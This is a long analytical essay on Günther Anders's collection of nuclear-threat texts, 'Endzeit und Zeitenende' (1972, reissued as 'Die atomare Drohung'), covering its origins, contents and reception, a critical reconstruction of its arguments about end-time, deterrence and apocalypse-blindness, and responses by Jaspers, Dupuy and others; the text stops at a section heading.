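# Günther Anders's essays on the nuclear threat: "Endzeit und Zeitenende" (1972) and "Die atomare Drohung" (1981)

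## How the collection came about and what it contains, 1945 to 1972

*Endzeit und Zeitenende* ("End-Time and End of Time", 1972) is a collection of eleven texts about nuclear weapons by the philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992). C. H. Beck in Munich published the 221-page book as volume 86 of its "black series" and reissued it in 1981 with a new preface as *Die atomare Drohung* ("The Nuclear Threat"). In the original title, "End-Time" means the age since 1945, in which humanity can destroy itself at any moment, and "End of Time" means that destruction. Anders wrote for a general public. The book opens with a fable and also includes lectures, theses and essays.

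### The author and the Promethean gap

Anders, then named Günther Stern, grew up in Breslau (now Wrocław, Poland) and Hamburg, the son of the psychologists Clara and William Stern. He studied with Martin Heidegger and took his doctorate in 1924 under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things present themselves in experience. He did not go on to an academic career. His plan for a second thesis, on the philosophy of music, failed around 1930, partly because of the political situation and partly because Theodor W. Adorno objected to it (Dries 2019, *Günther Anders und die 68er-Bewegung*). Anders worked as a journalist in Berlin and moved in the circle around Bertolt Brecht. He was married to Hannah Arendt from 1929 to 1937. He fled to Paris after the Reichstag fire of 1933 and went on to the United States in 1936, where he supported himself with odd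 jobs as a tutor, in factories and in Hollywood costume stores. In 1950 he returned to Europe with his second wife, the writer Elisabeth Freundlich, and settled in Vienna, where he became a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons. He reached his widest public in 1961 through his correspondence with Claude Eatherly, who had flown in the reconnaissance plane ahead of the Hiroshima bomber.

Anders was still in exile in the United States when he heard on the radio, in August 1945, that an atomic bomb had fallen on Hiroshima. He later recalled that his thinking and his imagination had gone on strike. He had faced the same difficulty before the bomb. In a 1944 diary entry that Pollmann quotes in *The Second Death*, Anders struggles with a report that the Germans had murdered seven thousand people, a figure far below the real toll of the Holocaust. He wrote that people ought at least to be able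 to grasp the enormity of what they can set in motion. He published the entry only in 1979.

Twelve years after that entry, Anders had a name for the problem, the "Promethean gap", after the Titan of Greek myth who brought fire to mankind. He describes it in the introduction to *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human") (Anders, 1956), a collection of essays on the shame people feel before their machines, on radio and television, on Samuel Beckett's play "Waiting for Godot" and on the bomb. Pollmann (2020), in *Fragmente aus der Endzeit*, defines the gap as the discrepancy between what people can technically produce and what they can think, imagine, feel and take responsibility for. Anders's own example is the hydrogen bomb, since people can build one but cannot adequately imagine what it would do. More information would not close the gap, because the engineers who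 know the weapon's exact yield are no better able than anyone else to imagine a dead city, or to feel a grief that matches it.

In the 1956 book, Anders also describes a method that fits the later collection. He called it "Gelegenheitsphilosophie" (occasional philosophy) and admitted that it looked like a hybrid of metaphysics and journalism. He started from something disturbing in the present, such as a television set or a weapon, and used it to explore basic philosophical questions. Dries and Walker (2023), in *Endzeitstimmungsbild*, treat the nuclear texts as model cases of this method, each a new attempt to understand an object that Anders did not believe he had fully understood.

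### The protests of 1958 and the invitation to Berlin

Anders wrote the early texts in response to West German politics. In 1957 Konrad Adenauer's government was considering nuclear weapons for the Bundeswehr, the new West German army, with the United States keeping control of them. That year eighteen physicists, including Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, opposed the idea in the Göttingen declaration. A mass campaign called "Kampf dem Atomtod" ("Fight Atomic Death") followed, led at first by the Social Democrats. According to Pollmann, one and a half million people took part in months of protests. The Social Democrats gave up the cause in 1959, when their Godesberg Programme committed them to NATO's doctrine of deterrence. The remaining opponents carried on outside parliament, and from 1960 they voiced their opposition at the Easter Marches.

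By April 1958 Anders was in demand, and a little amused by it. He wrote to Arendt on 2 April that, as a "so-called nuclear moral expert", he was supposed to deliver nothing but exclamation points. A friend from Europe complained that he had a nuclear *idée fixe* and was missing the rest of life. Anders partly agreed, answering that the bare question of whether the world would go on had no depth and that the apocalypse was indeed banal.

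In February 1959 the Students' Committee against Nuclear Armament brought Anders to West Berlin. The Soviet Union was pressing to absorb the western half of the city into East Germany, and President Eisenhower soon declared that he would accept even nuclear war to preserve West Berlin's status. Anders lectured at the Free University, held a seminar and left the students a set of theses. Wolfgang Fritz Haug, then a student and later a Marxist philosopher, said that the seminar and Anders's 1956 book were the founding moments of *Das Argument*, the journal he went on to edit. Anders was probably the journal's most frequent author in its first years.

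Pollmann criticises what Anders told the Berlin students. In the 1956 book Anders had developed his theory of moral action with both the Nazi camps and Hiroshima in mind, but in Berlin he simplified it and mentioned the murder of the Jews only in passing. Less than a year earlier, a court in Ulm had tried members of a Nazi killing squad who had murdered more than 5,000 Jewish men, women and children. It convicted them only as accessories, after pleas that responsibility had been fragmented. Anders did not mention the trial, which is hard to explain, since his lecture was about how the division of labour dissolves responsibility. Dries and Walker think much better of the collection as a whole and count it among his best books, because they find him more reflective and self-critical there than almost anywhere else. The two judgments are compatible, since the Berlin texts make up only part of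 the book and date from 1959, when he was addressing a movement at its height.

Anders dedicated the collection to Max Born, one of the Göttingen signatories. In *Der Begriff der Geschichte bei Günther Anders*, Mosshammer (2012) links the two men because both came from assimilated Jewish families in Breslau and because Born, a Nobel laureate in physics, had spent his last years appealing to the responsibility of scientists and warning of the bomb. Born died in 1970, two years before the book appeared.

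### The eleven pieces

Anders used the title "Die beweinte Zukunft" for two different works. One is the collection's opening fable, a version of the story of Noah, which Pollmann dates to 1961. The other is a diary piece that Mosshammer discusses under the heading "New York 1946" and that Anders printed in 1967 in his diary volume "Die Schrift an der Wand" ("The Writing on the Wall"). Its narrator lies in a hospital ward beside a gravely ill man and reflects that people are now frightened by the thought that everything, including the world, might be over. Both works use the image of weeping in advance for people who are still alive. The diary piece is not part of the collection, so its 1946 heading does not conflict with Mosshammer's dating of the collection's contents to the years 1958 to 1967.

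The diary piece has some importance because Anders later maintained that he had needed years before he could write about the bomb. If the date is right, he was already using the word "Endzeit" within about a year of Hiroshima. But Mosshammer thinks the hospital scene is probably invented, and Anders had two decades to revise the wording before it was published.

The order of the pieces is the same in later printings, such as the seventh edition of Anders's *Die atomare Drohung* (2003):

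1. "Die beweinte Zukunft" ("The Mourned Future"), the fable of 1961, in which Noah puts on mourning for the dead of tomorrow. It came out in 1964 as the opening piece of "Gegen den Tod" ("Against Death"), an anthology of German writers against the bomb. The editors were Bernward Vesper and Gudrun Ensslin, later a founder of the Red Army Faction, and they published it in their own small press.
2. "Der Sprung" ("The Leap"). Anders argues that the bomb takes a state off the scale of larger and smaller powers, since whoever can destroy everything is omnipotent and omnipotence has no degrees. Luxembourg with atomic bombs would be mightier than France without them. Such a state is also powerless, because its rivals can annihilate it in turn, and so the nuclear powers live in a system of mutual blackmail.
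3. "Über Verantwortung heute" ("On Responsibility Today"), the Free University lecture of 1959. Anders had already given an English version in Kyoto, at a peace march. A person who refuses to take part in murder, he told the students, has made only a beginning, because keeping one's own hands clean does not abolish murder.
4. "Atomarer Mord – kein Selbstmord" ("Atomic Murder, Not Suicide"). Anders wants people to stop saying that humanity might commit suicide. In a nuclear war certain people would kill others, most of whom had no say in the matter.
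5. "Unmoral im Atomzeitalter" ("Immorality in the Atomic Age"). The subtitle is "Warning during a Calm".
6. "Thesen zum Atomzeitalter" ("Theses for the Atomic Age"), the manifesto of 1959 for the Berlin students. Anders calls his contemporaries inverted utopians: utopians cannot make what they imagine, while people today cannot imagine what they make. The *Massachusetts Review* carried an English version in 1961/62, and Anders's *Theses for the Atomic Age* (2014) is a later printing in a volume of essays on his life and work.
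7. "Die Wurzeln der Apokalypse-Blindheit" ("The Roots of Apocalypse-Blindness"). Here Anders returns to the theme, and nearly to the title, of his 1956 essay on the bomb: the inability to grasp, in thought and feeling, a catastrophe of one's own making.
8. "Verharmlosung. Ihre Methoden" ("Playing Down: Its Methods"), on ways of making the danger look smaller than it is.
9. "Der hippokratische Eid" ("The Hippocratic Oath"), some thirty pages on the idea of a product strike, a refusal to work on goods because of what they will do.
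10. "Das monströseste Datum" ("The Most Monstrous Date"), a piece of a few pages.
11. "Die Frist" ("The Respite"), which takes up roughly the last fifty pages, almost a quarter of the book. It contains the fullest statement of the argument that people now live in a time they can only prolong.

The collection is a selection from a larger body of work. Over the same years, Anders also kept a diary of his journey to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, corresponded with Eatherly and, in 1964, gave a speech on the dead of three world wars, counting the coming one as the third. He gathered these texts in a separate volume, "Hiroshima ist überall" ("Hiroshima Is Everywhere"), in 1982.

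### The edition of 1972 and its reviewers

Beck printed 3,300 copies in 1972. Nobody can now establish how many it sold or how quickly, but the next edition did not appear until nine years later. Dries and Walker attribute the book's failure primarily to timing. The movement for which Anders had written the Berlin texts had, in his own word, perished. The Vietnam War had drawn attention away from the bomb, and a newer fear of environmental poisoning was growing; the Club of Rome's report "The Limits to Growth" appeared in the same year. Anders insisted that the nuclear danger was as great as before. He had himself helped shift attention to Vietnam, as a member of the Russell Tribunal on American war crimes from 1966 and with his 1968 book on the war, "Visit beautiful Vietnam".

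Anders was on friendly terms with the student left, but many of the students thought class and capital drove history, while he thought the decisive force was technology. In the introduction to his main work he had called the difference between the political philosophies of East and West secondary to it. Karl Marx had written that philosophers have only interpreted the world and that the point is to change it. Anders turned this around in the Vietnam book, writing that it was now at least as necessary to interpret the changes that had already taken place without anyone wanting them. This can hardly have been welcome in 1968 to readers who hoped for a revolution. His friend Herbert Marcuse became a mentor of the revolt, whereas Dries sees Anders as a prominent companion of it whom the students sought out mainly as a critic of the bomb. Wolfgang Kraushaar's chronicle of the movement, about 2,000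 pages long, mentions Anders eight times.

Dries and Walker add, more tentatively, that the unwieldy title and the pessimistic tone did not help. The title probably did some harm, because it relies on a distinction that readers can understand only after opening the book. The tone is a weaker explanation, because the same texts found many readers in the 1980s.

Hermann Mörchen, like Anders a former student of Heidegger, reviewed the book in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* on 25 March 1972 under the headline "Kassandra", after the Trojan prophetess whose true warnings nobody believed. In July the essayist Jean Améry, a survivor of Auschwitz, reviewed it in *Die Zeit*. He called Anders the most lucid critic of the technical world because Anders avoided the naivety of both those who merely fear technology and those who explain everything by economics. This position had left Anders outside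 every faction of the left.

Anders disagreed with the public's ranking of his books. When Marcuse told him that "Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen" was his best, he replied in a letter of 2 September 1978, quoted by Dries, that this made him somewhat sad. He wrote that he had cobbled that book together a quarter of a century earlier and that he thought "Endzeit und Zeitenende" and the Vietnam book were better.

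## The argument that the nuclear age can only be prolonged

The title "Endzeit und Zeitenende" reflects an argument that runs through "Die Frist" and the "Thesen zum Atomzeitalter". Human beings have the means to destroy themselves completely and cannot unlearn how to produce those means. Every later generation will therefore be able to do the same, so end-time, the age in which this danger exists, will last as long as humanity does. Anders draws one task from this argument, to make end-time endless.

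### Why no other age can follow

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Anders had already defended this step in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), a set of maxims, by imagining disarmament in stages. Governments first stop testing, though perhaps only because their stockpiles suffice and it would be uneconomical to make mankind "deader than dead". They then stop production and finally destroy every bomb they own. Even then, Anders argues, people would still "have" the bomb, because they would know how to make it. Burning the blueprints would not help either, because he calls them as indestructible as Plato's ideas, the eternal patterns of things. Production could resume any day, so complete disarmament would bring "hardly more than a respite or a postponement".

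In German a "Frist" is a period granted before something falls due, such as a stay on a debt. In the 1972 book Anders applies the word to time itself. Mosshammer cites the bluntest version of the argument, on page 55 of the 1981 edition, where Anders writes that people will either live on in this epoch or not at all, and that there is no third possibility. Nobody will look back on end-time as people in the Middle Ages could look back on antiquity. Anders saw a paradox in an age that is always close to its end, because the destruction could come at any hour, but also endless, because it lasts as long as there are people.

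Anders takes too little care with two assumptions. The first is that humanity became able to destroy itself in August 1945. The United States had only a handful of bombs then, and the capacity to wipe out humanity came later, with large arsenals of hydrogen bombs, if it came at all. The year 1945 makes sense only as the start of the development that produced those arsenals. The second assumption is that a nuclear war would kill everyone, which is uncertain. Survivors, however few and wretched, would be living in a later age and could remember this one. Strictly, Anders needs only the possibility of total destruction, which is hard to rule out, but he often writes as though any third world war would have to be the last.

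### Why the past would go too

Anders counts the dead and the unborn among the victims of a nuclear war. He writes in the *Commandments* that humanity is spread over time as well as over the globe, and that whoever kills the people of today also kills those of the past and future. The unborn would never live, and the dead would lose the only place they still have, the memory of the living. In "Die Frist" he calls the world after such a war a graveyard without survivors. He advises historians to begin their stories, even now, with "There will once have been a history".

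Anders's claim about the past can mean two things. The modest version is that no one would be left for whom the past mattered. The stronger version is that the past would lose its reality, or be "de-ontologized", a word for which Anders apologizes in Latin. The stronger version is doubtful, because Caesar would still have crossed the Rubicon even if nobody knew it. The modest version is enough for his purpose, since people in every generation have built, written and planted things expecting others to carry on with them, and a total war would defeat all those expectations at once.

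Other kinds of extinction would have the same effect. Anders mentions the natural philosophers who speculated about heat death, the final state of a universe that has run out of usable energy. The bomb differs in that living people could cause this loss soon, by a decision or a mistake.

His view of peace follows from this. Before 1945, history went on through peace and war alike. Now, he writes, peace is the condition for humanity, history and time to exist at all. By "peace" he can only mean the absence of a total nuclear war, because states have fought many other wars since 1945 without ending history.

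### The comparison with the first Christians

In the last part of "Die Frist", which has appeared in English as *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (Anders, 2019), Anders looks for earlier thinkers who might have prepared people for such an end. He finds hardly any, since the idea of an apocalypse without kingdom, a downfall with nothing after it, was new. Jews and Christians expected the kingdom of God to follow the end of the world. Believers in progress wanted the kingdom without the apocalypse, since they thought the world was improving anyway and needed no collapse first. Revolutionaries kept both, with the revolution as the apocalypse and the classless society as the kingdom. Even the nihilists of the nineteenth century, whom Anders calls "good old nihilists", wanted to do away with God and all values but never doubted that the world itself would remain.

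Anders nevertheless thought there was something to learn from the first Christians, because they too had to insist on a catastrophe that had not yet come. Jesus had told his disciples that the Son of Man would come before they had gone through the towns of Israel. When this did not happen, Paul's generation had to explain why the world was still there. Anders, who described himself as an unbeliever, saw his own position as similar to theirs. They too understood their time as a respite and regarded the existing world as merely "still there". Most of their contemporaries laughed at them, and they had to stop people from treating the delay as proof that they were wrong.

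He then sets out six differences:

| | The first Christians | People since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for expecting the end | None, as two thousand years have shown | The weapons exist |
| Human part in it | People's guilt brings it on | People manufacture it |
| The message | Good news: the future has begun | Terrible news: futurelessness has begun |
| Effect on history | Gives it a direction, towards the kingdom | Would cancel it, including what has already happened |
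| Task of those who know | To console believers when the end fails to come | To keep the end from coming |
| What follows the end | The kingdom of God | Nothing |

Some readers objected that Anders was borrowing religious words to make a secular problem sound falsely solemn. He replied that until 1945 the word "apocalypse" had referred to no real threat to the world, however sincere the prophets were. In his view, only the nuclear threat gives the word a literal meaning, and the theological use, in hindsight, was the metaphor. He knew that this would sound provocative.

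The answer works if "apocalypse" simply means the end of the world, but in the biblical tradition it also includes judgement and renewal. The literary scholar Klaus Vondung describes the apocalyptic thinker as someone who suffers from the world and longs for redemption. He argues that the bomb has "truncated" the apocalypse by leaving destruction without redemption. Mosshammer applies this term to Anders. Taken as an objection, it means that Anders keeps the emotional force of an old story after dropping the redemption that made sense of it.

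But Anders had announced the truncation himself with the words "without kingdom". He also drew a conclusion that sets him apart from Vondung's type. In the "Thesen" he says that he and those who think like him are apocalyptics only in believing that the end is possible, and that, unlike any apocalyptics before them, they oppose it. The dispute is therefore mostly about a word, and the four steps do not depend on it.

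### What survival proves, and what a permanent possibility implies

Anders considers a more serious objection, that the greatest danger has already passed. People say it came at the beginning, when one country had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and nobody had any experience with them. Since then the powers have learned to deter each other, so "the exam is already behind us". Anders replies that this mistakes "not yet" for "never". In his account, only the precondition of the catastrophe is behind us, and the catastrophe itself remains possible.

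Events after the book appeared support Anders. Mosshammer points to two incidents in 1983, when the powers had had nearly four decades of practice: a false alarm of an American missile attack on the Soviet Union and, some weeks later, the NATO exercise Able Archer. The record of survival is still some evidence about the risk. If the yearly risk of a nuclear war had been 5%, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one would have been under 2%. At a yearly risk of 1% the chance would have been about 44%, and at 0.1% about 92%. Survival so far is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but it barely helps distinguish a moderate risk from a low one. It is even weaker evidence about the risk of a war that leaves no survivors, since nobody could observe a record that included one.

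The following calculation, which is this report's and not Anders's, uses invented figures to illustrate how much it matters that the possibility of nuclear war never goes away. Suppose first that the risk stays at 1% a year for ever. The chance of a century without nuclear war is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Over two centuries it falls to 13%, and over a thousand years to less than one in twenty thousand, so war is practically certain in the long run if the risk stays constant.

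If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 1% in the first decade and halved every decade after that, it would never reach zero, so no later age would replace end-time. Yet the chance that the war never happens would be about 82%, because the risks for all future years add up to only 0.2.

A permanent possibility does not make the end inevitable. Anders does not say that it does, and his hope of making end-time endless would be senseless if it did. But his images are more fatalistic than his argument. He compares the situation to a sleigh racing unstoppably towards an abyss, and he describes a struggle that people must win again every day, with no lasting gain from earlier success. These images fit the first case much better than the second, in which the risk falls. He could fairly answer that nothing guarantees a falling risk, and that new nuclear powers or bad luck could raise it again. But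 the most important question is how fast people can reduce the risk, and the idea of end-time does not help answer it.

By Anders's reasoning, disarmament would not change the age either, because the knowledge would remain. But he describes end-time as a condition in which humanity can destroy itself at any moment and no later age can remove that possibility. Thorough disarmament would largely end the first part of this condition, though not the second. A government that had given up its warheads, fissile material and plants would need time to rebuild them, and others might notice and intervene. The world would still be in end-time as Anders defines it, but it could be far safer than it is now, so "hardly more than a respite" understates what disarmament could achieve.

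### Noah's mourning and the prophecy meant to fail

If the end is avoidable, a prophet of doom succeeds only if events prove him wrong. Anders illustrates this with the fable that opens the collection. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy retells it at length in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, working from a French version.

Noah has grown tired of announcing a flood that never comes and that nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth and covers his head with ashes, which only a man mourning a child or a wife may do, and walks into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah tells them that many have, and that they themselves are the dead. Amused, they ask when this happened. "Tomorrow," says Noah. The day after tomorrow, he explains, the flood will be something that has been, and no one will be left to remember or to mourn. He has come to mourn tomorrow's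 dead today, while there is still someone to do it. He goes home, takes off the sackcloth, washes his face and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks at the door. "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false," he says. Later a roofer joins them, because it is already raining over the mountains.

Noah's neighbours have heard about the flood many times, but now he speaks of their deaths as past. This makes them picture a world without mourners, and the carpenter comes because he wants the picture to be wrong. Anders described his own writing in the same way at the end of the "Thesen", where he says that he published them so that they would not come true, and that nothing would be more terrible than to be right. Costello's dissertation on Anders, *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True* (2014), takes its title from this idea.

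Dupuy observes that people do not thank such a prophet if the disaster comes, and they laugh at him if it does not. Dupuy quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, a fellow student of Anders at Marburg, who wrote of these alarmists that having been wrong "may have been their merit". But a false alarm and a successful warning look alike afterwards, and to tell them apart one would have to know how close war came and who prevented it. The absence of a nuclear war therefore can neither vindicate nor refute Anders by itself.

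Dupuy builds his own theory on the fable. He thinks people fail to act on a coming catastrophe because they do not believe what they know, and that more research will not change this. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy calls the ordinary view of time "occurring time". In this view, the future branches like a tree, and a warning describes a branch that people can then avoid. This is coherent, but he thinks a merely possible disaster does not move anyone. He therefore proposes "projected time", in which people treat the future as fixed and look back at the present from after the disaster, as Noah does.

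The difficulty with this proposal is that if the warning works, the disaster never happens, and then the fixed future contained nothing to warn about. Dupuy's solution is to hold on to an image of the future frightening and credible enough to trigger the actions that would block it, "barring an accident". The accident has a very small probability, ε, so deterrence works with probability 1 − ε, but only because ε is greater than zero. If failure were impossible, the catastrophe would no longer be part of the future, and the fear of it would disappear.

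Dupuy's argument is ingenious, but it requires readers to accept much more than Anders's does. Anders's carpenter needs no new theory of time, only the ordinary belief that he will drown unless somebody builds a boat. Dupuy also doesn't specify the period that ε covers. This matters because, as the earlier calculation shows, a 1% chance of an accident every year is a much greater risk than a 1% chance over the whole future.

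The fable is an imperfect analogy for the nuclear threat because the ark does not stop the flood. It lets some people survive, which makes Noah's announcement that nobody will be left false. In a nuclear war as Anders imagines it, there is no ark, so people can be saved only by preventing the war.

### History, survival and the worlds that have already ended

The historian Lutz Niethammer places Anders among ten thinkers of "posthistoire", including Ernst Jünger and Arnold Gehlen. Niethammer regards posthistoire less as a theory than as a mood among gifted intellectuals. In his account, they have lost a grand idea of history as a meaningful whole, and several of them see it replaced by a technical and social machinery that nobody steers any longer. If Anders belongs in this group, his idea of an end-time may reflect a generation's disappointment more than the nuclear threat.

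Mosshammer accepts the classification and adds that the thesis has failed because the nuclear war has not taken place. This confuses "not yet" with "never". The two ideas also differ, because a history that has lost its meaning can continue for centuries, whereas the end of time leaves no one alive. Niethammer's label better suits the second volume of Anders's "Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen" (1980), where technology has become the subject of history and people merely go along with it.

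The French philosopher Michaël Fœssel argues in *Après la fin du monde* (2012), a critique of apocalyptic reason, that people who organise their politics around preventing the end come to care about preserving life and stop asking what kind of world is worth living in. Anders could answer that nobody can improve a world that no longer exists, and that making peace the condition of everything else does not make it the only goal. This answer is right as far as it goes, but people can normally return to their other aims once an emergency ends, and Anders's emergency by definition has no end. He offers no rule for how much people may sacrifice to prevent the end of the world, or for how long.

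The philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, in *The Ends of the World* (2017), object to the idea that the end still lies ahead, since for the indigenous peoples of the Americas the world ended five centuries ago with the European conquest. Anders did write about past catastrophes. In "Das monströseste Datum" he dwells on 8 August 1945, when the Allies signed the London agreement that defined crimes against humanity, two days after Hiroshima and one day before Nagasaki. The best reply on his behalf is that the conquered peoples have descendants who remember, while total destruction would leave none. This preserves the distinction between past catastrophes and total destruction only at the level of the species, because some peoples did disappear along with their languages and everyone who could have mourned them. For them the graveyard without survivors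 is not a future danger. "We" in Anders's sentences therefore has to mean the species, a very recent and very abstract object of mourning.

The critics have the stronger argument on climate change, where, as the essayist Guillaume Paoli points out, extending the respite is not enough. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024), which tries replacing "atom" with "climate" in Anders's texts, similarly notes that he wanted to prevent an act, whereas protecting the climate requires people to act, and to build new forms of energy and production as well as stop old ones. An ordinary day of burning coal and oil makes the next one worse, so merely prolonging the present state of affairs uses up the respite, whereas in the nuclear case a day on which nobody fires a missile extends it.

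## Why people do not react, and what Anders asks of them

Somebody has to prolong the respite, and Anders did not expect governments to do it unprompted. He thought the owners of nuclear weapons could not understand the position the weapons put them in, and that the people under threat hardly noticed the threat. "Der Sprung" deals with the owners, and most of the other pieces with everyone else.

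### Omnipotence and blackmail

In "Der Sprung", Anders describes a nuclear state's omnipotence as a "God-status", but only in a negative sense, because it is the power to destroy. He calls states without the bomb "tolerated candidates for death", alive because nobody has yet chosen to kill them. The omnipotent state becomes powerless once a rival also has the bomb, and its weapons attract an attack because an enemy has good reason to aim at them first. Anders put this into a rhyme, "Rampen für Raketen sind Untergangsmagneten" (missile ramps are magnets of doom). In Mosshammer's summary, every nuclear state therefore blackmails itself as well as its rivals.

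This blackmail needs no ultimatum, because the bomb threatens people by existing, whatever its owners intend. Pollmann (2018), in *Apokalypse für Anfänger*, quotes Anders's description of the bomb as "blackmail turned into a thing". Anders also calls the threat itself totalitarian, because it extends to everyone's existence and nobody can escape it. On page 95 he writes that it turns the earth into a concentration camp with no way out. The comparison is bad. Camp guards starved and murdered their prisoners, whereas most people under the nuclear threat could go about their lives. The two situations are alike only in that strangers hold a power of life and death against which nobody can appeal, which is a serious charge even without the comparison.

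Anders also claims that nuclear weapons encourage repression at home. He attributes the persecution of suspected communists in the United States under Senator Joseph McCarthy largely to the American nuclear monopoly. But the monopoly had already ended when McCarthy made his first famous accusations in February 1950, because the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949. Fear over the loss of the monopoly is a likelier cause.

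His case against deterrence is better. Deterrence works only as long as every government with the bomb behaves rationally, and Anders thought nothing was more unreasonable than counting on reason. He writes that the more power people hold, the fewer inhibitions they have about using it. This is doubtful, since no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though the arsenals grew enormously. But he adds that a criminal may one day get the bomb and want the fame of having used it. One such person would be enough, and this danger will last indefinitely.

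### The dispute with Jaspers

In 1958 the philosopher Karl Jaspers published "Die Atombombe und die Zukunft des Menschen" ("The Atom Bomb and the Future of Man"). Jaspers feared both nuclear war and a totalitarian world state under Soviet rule. He thought such a state would put an end to any life worthy of human beings, and he was prepared to consider using the bomb, as a last resort, to prevent it. Anders called the book hollow. According to Pollmann, he accused Jaspers of a "two hells axiom", which reduced the whole nuclear question to a choice between nuclear war and totalitarian rule.

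Jaspers deserved a better answer from Anders. According to the reconstruction in Philosophie.ch's *Umkehr oder Untergang*, Jaspers believed that the Soviet Union had the stronger conventional forces and could defeat a West that had renounced nuclear weapons. The bomb might still be used, because the victors could drop it on people who resisted them. Jaspers also wanted the standoff to end. He called for a "new politics" in which states would give up part of their sovereignty, end secret dealings and replace force with law, though he knew the chances were close to nil.

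Anders's premises support Jaspers on the central point. If nobody can unlearn how to build the bomb, one state can give up its bombs while its rivals keep theirs. Anders also writes that Nazi rule remained "imperfect" without the bomb and that a nuclear monopoly would have been its crowning achievement. By the same reasoning, he should have worried about a Soviet monopoly.

Anders replies that nobody can defend freedom with a totalitarian threat, so Jaspers's two dangers are one. He is partly right, because a government that risks a world war to protect its own citizens' freedom also risks the lives of people in Asia, Africa and Latin America who never agreed to this. But this does not show that anyone would be safer if one side disarmed alone.

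Anders could not easily give Jaspers the simpler answer that dictatorships can fall, as those of Eastern Europe later did in 1989, while extinction is irreversible. He writes on pages 197 and 198 that the regimes of Hitler and Stalin fulfilled what the technical age is heading for and were not mere interludes. If that were true, Jaspers would have been right to treat totalitarian rule as a possibly final catastrophe.

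Anders was not consistent about deterrence either. Pollmann notes that he rejected both anti-Soviet thinking and the belief of many on the left that nuclear technology served humane purposes on their side of the Iron Curtain. Yet Mosshammer reports that in his 1964 speech on the three world wars, Anders excused the Chinese bomb as a mere reaction that protected China from attack. Every nuclear power can say the same of its own bomb. Philosophie.ch points out a problem for Jaspers too, since a government that is ready to use the bomb can hardly create the trust that his new politics requires.

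### The causes of apocalypse-blindness

Jaspers and Anders agreed that most people ignored the danger. Jaspers compared them to a patient who forgets his cancer. Anders asked what made the danger so easy to forget and offered several explanations.

Anders thought people do not react to the nuclear threat because it is too large. He coined the term "überschwellig" (supraliminal) for things too big to set off a reaction, as the opposite of "subliminal", the psychologists' word for a stimulus too faint to notice. He writes that the nineteenth-century worker felt his misery in his own body, whereas the terrible thing about "our atomic misery" is that people hardly feel it. He therefore wanted them to practise fear, and he turned a biblical commandment into "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself" (quoted in The Brooklyn Rail).

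Opinion polls from the time fit this explanation poorly. Costello cites surveys from the late 1950s in which most West Germans rejected nuclear arms, and one answer was that they were "the greatest danger that ever existed". Anders could reply that people can know a weapon is dangerous without being able to imagine what it does. But then people can oppose the bomb without closing the Promethean gap, and the gap matters less for politics than he thought. The size of the danger also can't explain why public fear receded in the 1960s, since the danger had not shrunk. Habit explains this better, and Anders also allows for it in what he calls "apocalypse-laziness" and "apocalypse-indifference".

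**Distance between act and victim.** Pressing a button is easier than killing a person face to face. Someone who launches a missile at another continent never sees the dead and has no need to hate them. Anders concludes that the next world war would be the most hate-free war in history. He imagines a bored soldier who ends the world by responding to a signal lamp. He writes that people would "switch it off" rather than destroy it in a rage. He calls this the "end of malice", meaning that evil deeds no longer require evil people.

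The idea that the last war might be free of hatred is convincing for a missile crew on duty. It is less convincing for the years before a war, when governments have to persuade taxpayers that they need the weapons and the newspapers would hardly be free of hatred. Anders himself says on page 116 that the arms industry needs political tension and therefore creates it.

The distance is greatest when people leave the decision to machines. Anders argues that they then give up their autonomy and make themselves superfluous. "Inhuman deeds are today deeds without humans," he writes (p. 200). A war that nobody had decided on would look like a natural disaster, which would hide the role of the people who had built and installed the machines. The false alarm of 1983 shows why this worry was reasonable. The Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the early-warning system was wrong, and an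 automatic response would have left no room for his judgement. But Anders goes too far when he concludes that humane behaviour is only an interlude between the animals and an age of total technology, because a worry about launch procedures cannot support a prediction about the whole of history.

One worker makes a valve, another wires a circuit and a third checks the invoices. None of them makes a bomb, so none feels responsible for it. Anders calls this "Gewissensteilung", a division of conscience to match the division of labour. In his 1956 book he wrote that modern workers regard what they make as "beyond good and evil". He now claims that in 1963 the defence industry supported 18 million Americans and their dependants, who worked towards mass death while remaining "completely normal and personally highly decent". The figure would be about a quarter of the American labour force and is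 probably far too high, but his argument does not depend on it. This is the most persuasive of his explanations because it accounts for the silence of people who are neither stupid nor cruel.

Governments minimised the nuclear danger by presenting the bomb as protection. In *Appetite for destruction*, van Munster and Sylvest (2019) connect this with Anders's remarks on Coca-Cola, which creates the thirst it promises to quench. The bomb likewise appeared as a defence against a danger it helped to create. Anders also objected to the word "test" for explosions whose fallout was already reaching people. In 1957 Adenauer minimised tactical nuclear weapons by describing them as little more than a further development of artillery.

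Officials also told citizens that they were not competent to judge. Anders answered that democracy means deciding on matters outside one's own job, and that citizens who "meddle" in nuclear policy are only interfering in their own business. He is right, though the movement did not fully follow this principle. Costello notes that the public relied on famous physicists to explain the dangers of a weapon that some of those physicists had helped to build.

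Anders partly blames consumer habits. Shops deliver goods promptly, he argues, so people lose the experience of waiting and working for something uncertain. The future then seems like a stock of things that are practically there already, and Anders writes that the only intact tomorrow is the commercial one. People who no longer understand what a future is cannot grasp that they might have none. This is his weakest explanation. Western consumers also took out mortgages and paid into pensions, which requires a firm belief in the distant future. East Germans waited years for a car, and there is no sign that this made them more alert to the bomb.

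These causes leave out a simpler one, which is that most people could do nothing about nuclear weapons. Someone who knows this may understand the danger and still prefer to think about things he can influence. Frightening the neighbours would then help only if somebody also gave them something they could do.

### Murder, not suicide

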